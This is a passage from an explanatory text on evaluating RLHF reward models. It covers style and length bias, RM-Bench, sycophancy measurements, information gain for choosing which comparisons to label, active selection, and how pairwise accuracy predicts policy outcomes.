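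Some of the bias did come from the training data. In 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that a model could develop a significant formatting bias even when biased data made up less than 1% of its training data. In the team's 9,000 training comparisons, that would be fewer than 90, and a random check of 500 labels would probably include no more than five of them.

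### RM-Bench

The benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model will choose a worse answer because of its style. It has roughly 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each comes with a right answer and a wrong one, unlike style-only pairs, in which neither answer is more correct. The two answers mostly come from the same model, GPT-4o, so that the reward model can't succeed just by recognising the stronger model's writing.

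The wrong answers are hard to spot. For chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error, and people checked the results. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and used tests or known solutions to pick one right and one wrong. For safety, the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. The harmful answers came from a different, uncensored model.

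Each answer then appears in three styles, namely concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. Three versions of the right answer against three of the wrong one make nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
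| **Right, detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Hard accuracy is the average accuracy over the three cells in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that confused superposition with entanglement. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

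Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows some of their results in per cent. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
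| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average but did slightly worse than guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. Its hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM strongly favours elaborate answers, while SOLAR does better when the right answer is the plainer one. A model can therefore achieve high hard accuracy through a bias against long answers, so reports of hard accuracy should always include easy accuracy.

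Scoring qualities separately didn't solve the problem. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong answers only in the safety section. Policies trained directly on comparisons were somewhat more accurate as reward models than ordinary reward models trained on the same data, averaging 57.5 to 62.1% against 52.2 to 60.1%.

Liu and colleagues tested whether hard accuracy predicts the result of training. They used four reward models, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and four policies, each optimised against one of the reward models by policy gradient training with identical settings. They measured how much each policy's score on a chat benchmark changed when the benchmark controlled for style. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat had produced policies that relied less on style. A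 similar test for length alone gave the same pattern. With only four reward models, though, even a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in 24.

The evidence is weaker for overall ability. RM-Bench scores correlated with the policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, and having that choice makes a borderline result less convincing. They caution that the link may not hold for other base models or training methods.

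The concise answers also differ from the detailed ones in more than style. In chat, they average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the detailed wrong answers average about 400. A reward model that prefers the longer answer may be scoring it higher for the correct information it contains.

### What newer tests find

Length bias has changed direction in some newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it more often when it was short, and sometimes preferred the wrong answer to the long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.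 Bharadwaj and colleagues saw something similar when they trained reward models on extra examples designed to discourage each feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

Fein and colleagues also found an order effect. Reward models score each answer separately rather than comparing two side by side, but the position of the correct option within a list of options still mattered, with deviations of 2 to 28%. Prefacing a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

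To measure agreement with the user, the researchers took questions that each reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models sided with the user in 24 to 63% of cases. When the user suggested the right answer, the models agreed in 60 to almost 100% of cases. Both figures matter because a reward model that ignored users altogether would do well on the wrong suggestions. Removing a single direction from the model's internal representation reduced length bias, but doing the same for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right.

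*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses free-form answers instead. For each prompt containing a misconception, the researchers sampled 64 answers that went along with it and 64 that corrected it, then counted the prompts on which a reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. This happened on a substantial share of prompts across several reward models. Averaging makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one answer, but corrections may tend to be longer or blunter, so agreement may not be the only cause of the difference in scores.

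Written rules don't reliably prevent systematic errors in judgements. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward with a visible coefficient for each behaviour, using judgements that the language model Gemma had made under a set of written principles. The principles discouraged sycophancy, but its coefficient was positive. Because the coefficient is visible, engineers can notice the error and force the coefficient to zero or below.

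Formatting can also matter when a reward model picks the right answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3 comparisons, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But when they chose correctly, RRM-32B's reasons failed to match a reference explanation 59.0% of the time, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Some mismatched reasons praised bullet points when empathy was the deciding factor. The policy trained with RRM-32B deteriorated, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. This is suggestive, but it is one pair of models, and Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the reasons against them.

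### Bias or a real preference for fuller answers

Suppose labellers care only about completeness, and 100 extra words usually add enough of it to raise the log-odds of an answer being preferred by 0.3. If the regression leaves completeness out, it will give a length effect of 0.3 per 100 words, the same as if labellers ignored completeness and simply liked long answers. Removing the effect would correct an error if labellers like length, but would discard something people want if they care about completeness. It's impossible to tell from the labels alone which is true.

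Both are probably true to some extent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, and that length tends to occur with sycophancy. A regression that includes length but not agreement with the user can therefore attribute an effect of sycophancy to length. The raw correlation between length and reward can even have the wrong sign. In tests by Fein and colleagues, one of the newer Skywork models had a correlation of 0.27 between answer length and score across a broad benchmark, but penalised length when correctness stayed the same.

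Regression deals with this by holding quality constant statistically. It works on existing data from real choices between natural answers. But it assumes that the formula includes every aspect of quality that correlates with length. A single strength score per model doesn't achieve that, because a model's longer answers may be better than its shorter ones. The simple formula also assumes that an extra 100 words matter as much in a 50-word answer as in a 1,000-word one. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis of emotional tone, acknowledges that unmeasured factors may remain, such as a real link between a positive tone and a good answer.

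Controlled rewriting directly changes a feature of an answer, such as its length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows why one rewrite isn't enough to isolate that feature's effect. Suppose a short answer with typos scores 2.0. A language model makes it longer but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to 2.9. The 0.9 increase reflects both changes. If the model then shortens the new version, the typos stay corrected and the score is, say, 2.5. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives a length effect of 0.4. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their pairs this way.

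Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effects of everything else. Correcting typos fits the first assumption well, since a language model will do it whether it is lengthening or shortening. But a rewriter is likely to add examples when lengthening and cut them when shortening, which violates the assumption and makes the estimate for length include the value of the examples.

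Even a perfect rewrite shows only how much length affects a choice, and someone still has to decide whether length should matter. The team could use the regression on its 10,000 comparisons to find the largest effects, then rewrite 200 answers to vary the most important feature. Both its labellers and experts with time to check the content would then compare the original and rewritten answers. If that feature is length, and the labellers prefer the longer versions but the experts find nothing useful in the extra words, the labellers are biased towards length. If the experts also prefer the longer versions and can point to the useful information they add, correcting for length would make the reward model worse.

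## Measuring how much a judgement teaches the reward model

Suppose the team's experts also prefer the longer answers, so its labellers were right. Another thousand comparisons between long and short answers would then be accurate, but the reward model would learn little from them because it already scores long answers higher. The team would do better to spend the money on pairs whose labels would change the reward model, if it could identify those pairs before paying for the labels.

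### Information gain

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward after a judgement. Researchers measure this uncertainty as entropy, in bits. When one of two outcomes has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90:10 chance has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

Suppose only two reward functions fit the data so far and they are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the reward is 1 bit. For a new pair of answers, one function predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other predicts 0.1. Bayes' rule raises the first function's probability from 50% to 90% if the labeller chooses A, and lowers it to 10% if the labeller chooses B. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the label provides 0.53 bits of information.

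For another pair, both functions predict 0.5, so the label can't favour one function over the other and teaches the reward model nothing. Yet before labelling, the outcomes of the two pairs are equally hard to predict.

The general formula, for equally likely reward functions, is

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew the true reward function. Metz and colleagues call this part aleatoric, or irreducible, and use "epistemic" for the part that more feedback can remove.

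| Predictions of the two functions | Uncertainty about the label (bits) | Irreducible part | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The value of a label also depends on earlier labels. After one labeller has chosen A in the first pair, a second labeller's judgement of the same pair is worth only 0.21 bits. Careless labelling lowers the value too. The team's error rate was estimated earlier at 15.4%. If labellers flip that share of preferences, the predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.78 and 0.22, and the first label is worth 0.23 bits instead of 0.53.

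### Disagreement within an ensemble

A model with billions of weights can represent too many reward functions to list, so researchers usually use an ensemble instead, which is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Each member serves as one hypothesis about the reward. If four members give A a 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 chance of winning, the formula gives 0.29 bits. If all four give 0.55, the same average, the result is zero.

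Many researchers use a simpler measure, the standard deviation of the members' scores. It is safer to calculate this for the difference between two answers' scores than for each answer's score alone. If one member's scores are all 10 points higher than another's, the standard deviation for each answer is 5, which looks like serious disagreement, but both members make the same predictions about which answer is preferred.

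An ensemble of five separate reward models takes five times as much compute to train and run as one model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by placing several small networks on top of one language model with fixed weights. The language model, which uses most of the compute, then runs only once per answer.

Ensembles, which engineers also use to limit overoptimisation, show uncertainty only where their members disagree. If the labellers favour long answers, every member will probably learn to favour them too, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right. The problem is worse when the members are small networks on top of one shared language model. If that model fails to represent a subtle factual error, none of the networks can detect the error, however many there are.

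### The size of the update

Engineers can also measure how much a comparison changes the reward model, a quantity Metz and colleagues call learning impact. Under the Bradley-Terry penalty, each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down, with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer. If the model gave A a 73% chance of being chosen, the push is 0.27 when the labeller chooses A and 0.73 when the labeller chooses B. Before the label is known, the expected push is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gave to A. This is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.02 when p is 99%.

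Calculating the push takes one run of the reward model on each answer. Calculating the resulting change in the weights takes about as much compute as training on the comparison once.

Large updates are not always useful, though. If people choose at random between the two responses in a pair, the expected update for that pair stays at its maximum however many labels the model has already seen for it. Wrong labels can produce even larger updates. If the model is rightly 99% sure that A is better, a mistaken label for B produces an update 99 times as large as a correct label for A. The largest updates may therefore be a better guide to which labels need checking than to which ones taught the model most.

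The change in loss on held-out comparisons is more reliable, because a harmful update raises that loss. Measuring it exactly for each of the team's 9,000 training comparisons would take 9,000 training runs, each leaving out one comparison. Leaving out 900 at a time takes ten runs, but gives only one value per batch.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how performance changes with the amount of data. The team could train reward models on random samples of 1,125, 2,250 and 4,500 comparisons, then on all 9,000, and test each model on the same 1,000 comparisons. The three smaller runs together take less compute than the full one. If the last doubling raises accuracy from 67% to 69%, another 9,000 comparisons of the same kind will probably add about two points, or slightly less.

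Small gains are hard to detect with a test of this size. If two reward models disagree on 10% of the test comparisons, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about one percentage point. A curve that starts flat may still rise with more data, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from their first 2,000 comparisons.

The best-of-n study by Aouad and colleagues covers a much wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They fitted curves to the best reference reward for their smallest reward model, trained on noise-free labels. Growth with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation, and growth with the logarithm itself explained 99.0%, so this model's results don't distinguish between the two. Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57.1%. By the square-root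 formula, going from 9,000 to 18,000 comparisons would bring about 11% of the total gain between 600 and 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest version to 1,000 in the largest. The curve therefore partly measures the benefit of more varied prompts. A team that keeps buying comparisons on the same prompts may see its curve flatten sooner.

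### Coverage

Coverage is the share of prompts and answers a reward model will face that resemble something in its training data. To estimate it, engineers convert texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. If 820 of 1,000 prompts from real users have a close neighbour among the training prompts, coverage is 82%. This estimate needs no labels and little computing, but it depends on the distance cutoff for a close neighbour and on which differences the embeddings capture.

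Coverage of individual answers can be misleading, because a reward model learns from the differences within pairs. Suppose all 9,000 of the team's pairs differ in length, but only 50 contain one polite answer and one rude one. In a logistic regression on pairs where either answer is about equally likely to be preferred, with each difference counted as one unit, the standard error would be 0.02 for the effect of length and 0.28 for politeness. Even if the dataset contains thousands of polite answers and thousands of rude ones, the reward model learns little about politeness from them if they rarely appear in the same pair.

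*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats choosing which pairs to label as a problem of experimental design, the branch of statistics for getting the most from a limited number of measurements. Its guarantee on the number of labels needed depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas most earlier guarantees covered only the worst case.

### Comparing four public datasets

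Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, proposed metrics for the scale, label noise and information content of whole datasets. They compared four datasets, ranging from about 30,000 to 200,000 examples: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (in which language models produced both the answers and the ratings), Chatbot Arena votes released by LMSYS, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. They trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested each reward model on RewardBench and on held-out comparisons from the dataset it was trained on.

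The scale metric is the accuracy gained each time the training data doubles. SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, at 2.4 to 4.7% depending on the base model. Larger base models gained less than smaller ones on every dataset. Shen and colleagues also calculated how much of each dataset a reward model needs to reach 95% of its final accuracy. SafeRLHF required at least half, while HH-RLHF required 10 to 25%. Most of HH-RLHF therefore adds little to a model's accuracy on HH-RLHF's own labels.

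More data helped less on RewardBench, and sometimes lowered the score. At every sample size, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A dataset's coverage seems to have mattered more than its size. Overfitting may also play a part, since *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier observations that language models converge quickly in this kind of training and can get worse with too much data.

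Shen and colleagues measured noise tolerance by flipping 30% of the training labels and dividing the resulting accuracy by the peak accuracy. The table shows the percentage of peak accuracy retained.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
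| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are very robust, and suggest that better datasets tolerate more noise. But the ratio of accuracy under noise to peak accuracy overstates robustness, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model with a peak accuracy of 70% would retain 71% of it even if noise reduced the model to guessing. If it retained 90%, its accuracy would be 63%, and it would have lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The ratio can also be high because the reward model had learned little to begin with, as with HH-RLHF in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, so the two accuracies are more informative than their ratio.

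The flipped labels also pushed the predicted probabilities towards 50%. On UltraFeedback, this lowered the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.183 to 0.086. A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model can achieve an error of zero by always predicting the average label. That average is 50% when each pair is counted in both orders, as they recommend.

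They measured information content using the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. They called pairs below 0.8 "high information". HH-RLHF had many more pairs of similar answers than UltraFeedback. Compared with training on a random sample of the same size, training only on the high-information pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with at least a billion parameters.

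Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. The small embedding model may be too crude to measure what a much larger reward model can learn, or the value of a pair may depend on the base model. The definition of information gain supports the second explanation, because it depends on what a model has already learned. Dissimilarity is also a poor substitute for information gain. It would rate a pair with one gibberish answer as highly informative, but not a pair of calculations that differ in one digit, even though the calculations could teach the model to check the arithmetic.

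### Six kinds of feedback

A comparison with two possible outcomes provides at most 1 bit of information. A rating from 1 to 10 can provide up to 3.3 bits, and a demonstration potentially much more. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models learn from different kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six involved moving a body, such as a walker or a swimmer, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving.

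The researchers simulated the feedback using each environment's true reward and expert policies trained on it. There were six types:

- ratings of a short stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two stretches
- demonstrations by an expert policy
- corrections, which pair a stretch with an expert's better version
- descriptions, which give a value to a cluster of similar situations and actions
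- descriptive preferences, which compare two clusters

For each type of feedback, they trained reward models on about 10,000 items and then trained agents on the learned rewards. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best in the swimming environment. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions were also the most robust to added noise, while the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, perhaps because it made the reward model focus on pairs with a clear difference.

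Reducing the amount of feedback hurt comparisons less than ratings and descriptions. This is some evidence against using only the number of possible replies to measure how much a judgement teaches. But the researchers set the rating scale and the clusters using the full dataset, so the smaller samples don't show exactly what a smaller study would have produced.

Descriptions worked well, which fits the earlier framework's suggestion that feedback about features may generalise more widely than feedback about single examples. This doesn't show that people's descriptions would work as well, because the simulation calculated each description by averaging the true reward over a cluster. A person would find that hard to do once, let alone 10,000 times. The tests also used small networks in control tasks, and the researchers leave language models to future work.

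The experiments also tested disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Averaging the rewards learned from all six types matched the best single type in one running environment, but did no better than the average type in a walking one. Giving more weight to reward models with less internal disagreement did not reliably fix this. The researchers suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated, which would have given too much weight to reward models that were wrong but had little internal disagreement.

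### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection decides which pairs to send to labellers by estimating how informative each would be. *CoAct* (2026) describes two common scores. One is higher for prompts where the policy's answers have higher entropy, and the other is higher for pairs whose predicted preference is closer to 50%. Both scores can be high because of noise rather than anything worth learning. Answers to a request for a poem have high entropy because many different poems would be acceptable, and a predicted preference of 50% may mean that the two answers are equally good.

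This is a serious problem when people supply the labels. In the earlier study of student preferences, labellers agreed on 55% of hard pairs and 82% of easy ones, which implies error rates of about 34% and 10% if each group has a single error rate. A single label would then give at most 0.07 bits of information about which answer is better on a hard pair, compared with 0.53 on an easy one, so the team would need roughly seven times as many labels to learn the same amount from hard pairs. But labels on easy pairs mostly match what the model already predicts. The most useful pairs are those where the model is uncertain and the labellers are reliable.

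Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained policies directly on comparisons between the policies' own fresh answers, without a separate reward model. Their method first chose the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The control used the same number of labels on random pairs. They tested four policies with up to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5.

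Active selection did not consistently improve win rate. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a strong reward model as judge, both methods won about 50 to 60% of comparisons against the starting policy. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection. The extra time might be acceptable if it saved expensive human labels, but there was no sign that it would.

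Active selection did prevent some failed runs. When Oh and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma policy to be harmless, random selection lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection changed it by less than half a point. The averages for random selection reflect a few collapsed runs, and the differences were much smaller with the stronger base models.

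Melikidze and colleagues report a much better result. For each prompt, they generated answers from a pool of 30 language models, predicted each answer's score and uncertainty with an ensemble, and had a large language model judge one selected pair of answers. They updated the ensemble after each batch of prompts. Their best methods matched or beat static methods, including random selection, with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

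However, the successful methods did not choose the most uncertain pairs. Suppose three answers have predicted scores of 2.0 ± 0.2, 1.8 ± 1.0 and −1.0 ± 0.3. An older method called InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preferences. Here that is the first two answers, because the first one's chance of winning could be anywhere from 27% to 80%. DeltaUCB, one of the new methods, picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly win by the largest margin. Here that is the second and third, because the second one's chance of winning could be as high as 98%. The new methods outperformed InfoMax and similar approaches, both for reward models and for policies trained directly on the comparisons. One possible reason is that labels on pairs with a large difference contain fewer mistakes.

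Oh and colleagues also favoured pairs with a large predicted difference, so favouring such pairs can't by itself explain the better result. The range of answers probably matters. Thirty models of different sizes and families produce both very good and very bad answers, while several answers from one policy tend to be similar, which leaves less to choose between. Models supplied the labels in both studies, so neither shows how well active selection works when the labels come from tired or inconsistent people.

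The team would struggle to settle the question with its own data. If doubling the dataset adds two points of accuracy, buying 1,000 more random comparisons would add about 0.3. If selected comparisons were six times as efficient, they would add about 1.5. That 1.2-point difference is barely larger than the standard error on the team's test set. Unless it can afford a much larger experiment, the team should probably use the 1,000 labels for kinds of prompt that its dataset barely covers, and choose the pairs within them at random.

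## Testing the reward model's rankings on held-out comparisons

The team can now test its reward model on the 1,000 comparisons that it kept out of training, which takes only minutes.

### Pairwise accuracy and its sampling error

The share of pairs that the reward model orders as the labels do is its ranking accuracy, which benchmarks usually call pairwise accuracy. If the team's model gets 708 of the 1,000 pairs right, its accuracy is 70.8%, with a standard error of

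√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of pairs) = √(0.708 × 0.292 / 1,000) = 1.44 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that in each direction, giving 70.8% ± 2.8 points. Halving the margin would take 4,000 pairs. Correcting for the labellers' estimated error rate, as described earlier, raises the accuracy to 80% but widens the margin to 4.1 points.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the team had instead collected four answers to each prompt and labelled all six pairs. A thousand pairs would then cover only 167 prompts, and a reward model that handles one prompt badly may get several of its pairs wrong. If the results for pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the variance doubles (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2) and the margin of error grows from 2.8 to 4.0 points.

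### Ranking more than two answers

A test can imitate best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model has to find the best of n answers. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer gets the highest score. Guessing gives 25% with four answers, compared with 50% with two.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) calculated both kinds of accuracy on the same answers. Their benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles, and each answer has a prompt for which it is the only suitable one. One set contains four definitions of armed robbery, where one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 70.0% of the pairs correctly but picked the right answer out of four 49.2% of the time.

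To pick the right answer, the model has to get three pairs right. If its errors were independent, it would do this 34% of the time (0.7³). It did better because errors cluster: when a reward model scores the right answer too low, it tends to rank it below several of the others. With a pairwise accuracy of 70% on such sets, best-of-four accuracy can be anywhere from 10%, if every failure involves just one wrong pair, to 70%, if every failure involves all three.

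When the test set includes a full ranking of the answers, a rank correlation can make use of it. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. Without ties, this is just twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between each answer's two ranks:

Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

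Suppose a reward model ranks four answers correctly except that it swaps the top two. Five of the six pairs are still ordered correctly, so accuracy is 83%, tau is 0.67 and Spearman's correlation is 0.8. Swapping the bottom two gives the same three figures, although only swapping the top two changes which answer best-of-four returns.

Best-of-four accuracy distinguishes these cases, but it scores picking the second-best answer the same as picking the worst. If a reference reward is available, researchers can instead measure the gain by subtracting the average reference score from the picked answer's score and dividing the result by the best score minus the average. With reference scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 2, so picking the second-best answer gives 0.5 and picking the worst gives −1.

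### Log loss and calibration

Unlike the ranking measures, log loss depends on how confident the reward model is. It is the same penalty that engineers use to train the reward model, but averaged over held-out pairs. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.69.

Suppose two reward models each rank 80% of pairs correctly. The first always scores the two answers 1 point apart, which implies 73% confidence in its ranking, and the second always scores them 3 points apart, which implies 95%. The first model's log loss is 0.51. The second's is 0.65, barely better than always predicting 50%, because each mistake made at 95% confidence has a loss of 3.05.

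To calculate the calibration error, researchers group pairs by the model's confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of pairs the model ranked correctly. The cautious model has an error of 7 percentage points and the confident one has an error of 15. If the two models rank answers identically, this difference in calibration can affect policy gradient training but not best-of-n sampling.

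### Building the test set

Training and test data should be split by prompt, not by pair of answers. If the same prompt appears in both, the reward model may score well by memorising which answer people preferred. If the test set is a public benchmark, developers may also have trained on it or tuned their models against it.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, and checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations of language models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, but part of that drop comes from the extra wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in the RewardBench 2 format, and 90.1% when Lai and colleagues split each set of answers into three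 pairs and left out one domain.

The source of the answers can also bias a test. Malik and colleagues scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on, or from related models. If most of the right answers in a test came from one family, reward models built on that family would have an advantage. The benchmark therefore draws on 20 language models. For prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, it uses a single model for all four answers, to separate obeying the instruction from general quality.

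In the factuality domain, reward models had more trouble catching mistakes that language models made on their own than mistakes the language models were asked to make. The researchers used both kinds because using only natural mistakes would have left too few prompts. They also discarded around 30% of the prompts because two language models disagreed about which answer was accurate. This removed wrong labels, but probably also some of the hardest valid cases.

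Small domains make an overall score less precise. The precise-instruction domain has 160 prompts, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of 7.6 points, yet the domain counts as much towards the average as one with 495 prompts.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular person, which general benchmarks leave out. They took 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person asking wanted, and had a language model write one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters scored the first kind of answer about 4.9 out of 5 on the criteria and the second about 1.5. No reward model exceeded 75.9% accuracy in any of the three domains.

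The reward models did better than guessing even though they saw nothing about the person. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because personal criteria overlap with what most people want. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, with average helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers, so the test doesn't completely isolate personal fit. Adding the person's earlier questions to the reward model's input lowered accuracy, but first turning those questions into a list of likely criteria mostly restored it.

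A test can also check whether a reward model's ranking stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Zhou and Li gave each model three versions of the same prompt and counted how often it ranked the four answers in the same order for all three. This needs no labels, but a model that is always wrong in the same way would get a perfect score.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

A good test score is useful only if it predicts what happens when someone optimises against the reward model. To measure whether it does, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each larger set of flips included the smaller ones, so two models whose shares differed by ten percentage points had training sets that disagreed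 on 10% of labels.

Each reward model then served in turn as the reference reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairings. To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated how often the proxy and the reference ranked a pair of answers to a RewardBench prompt the same way. They also optimised the Llama model against every reward model, using best-of-n with 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts, and using PPO, a common policy gradient method, without a KL divergence penalty.

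To measure the result, they used what they call the normalised drop ratio. With R as a policy's average reference reward, it is

(R after training on the proxy − R at the start) / (R after training on the reference − R at the start)

If the starting policy averages 0, and training raises the average to 2.0 with the reference and 1.4 with the proxy, then the ratio is 0.7. A negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse. Wen and colleagues describe the ratio as a measure of regret, although higher values are better, and their definition of the two policies appears to swap them. True regret compares the policy with the best one attainable at the same KL divergence, but nobody can compute that best policy for a language model. The ratio instead uses a policy trained on the reference with identical settings, so it can exceed 1 if that training run went badly.

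The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The policy from the most accurate reward model had an average reciprocal rank among the alternatives of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, where first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. Choosing the most accurate reward model was therefore sensible but often didn't produce the best policy.

One reason accuracy can't do better is that it is symmetric. If reward model A agrees with B on 80% of pairs, then B agrees with A on 80%. But training on A and judging by B can give much better or worse results than training on B and judging by A, and the measured ratios showed no clear symmetry. Accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, including those whose order makes no difference to training.

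Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would predict if a proxy were simply the reference reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The share of any gain in proxy reward that is real would then be

d = variance of reference reward / (variance of reference reward + variance of noise)

They calculated the link to accuracy numerically, but it also has a short exact form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

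If the noise varies as much as the reference reward, d is 0.5 and accuracy is 75%, so half of each gain in proxy reward is also a gain in reference reward. At 80% accuracy, the share is 65%. Under these assumptions, the reference reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls.

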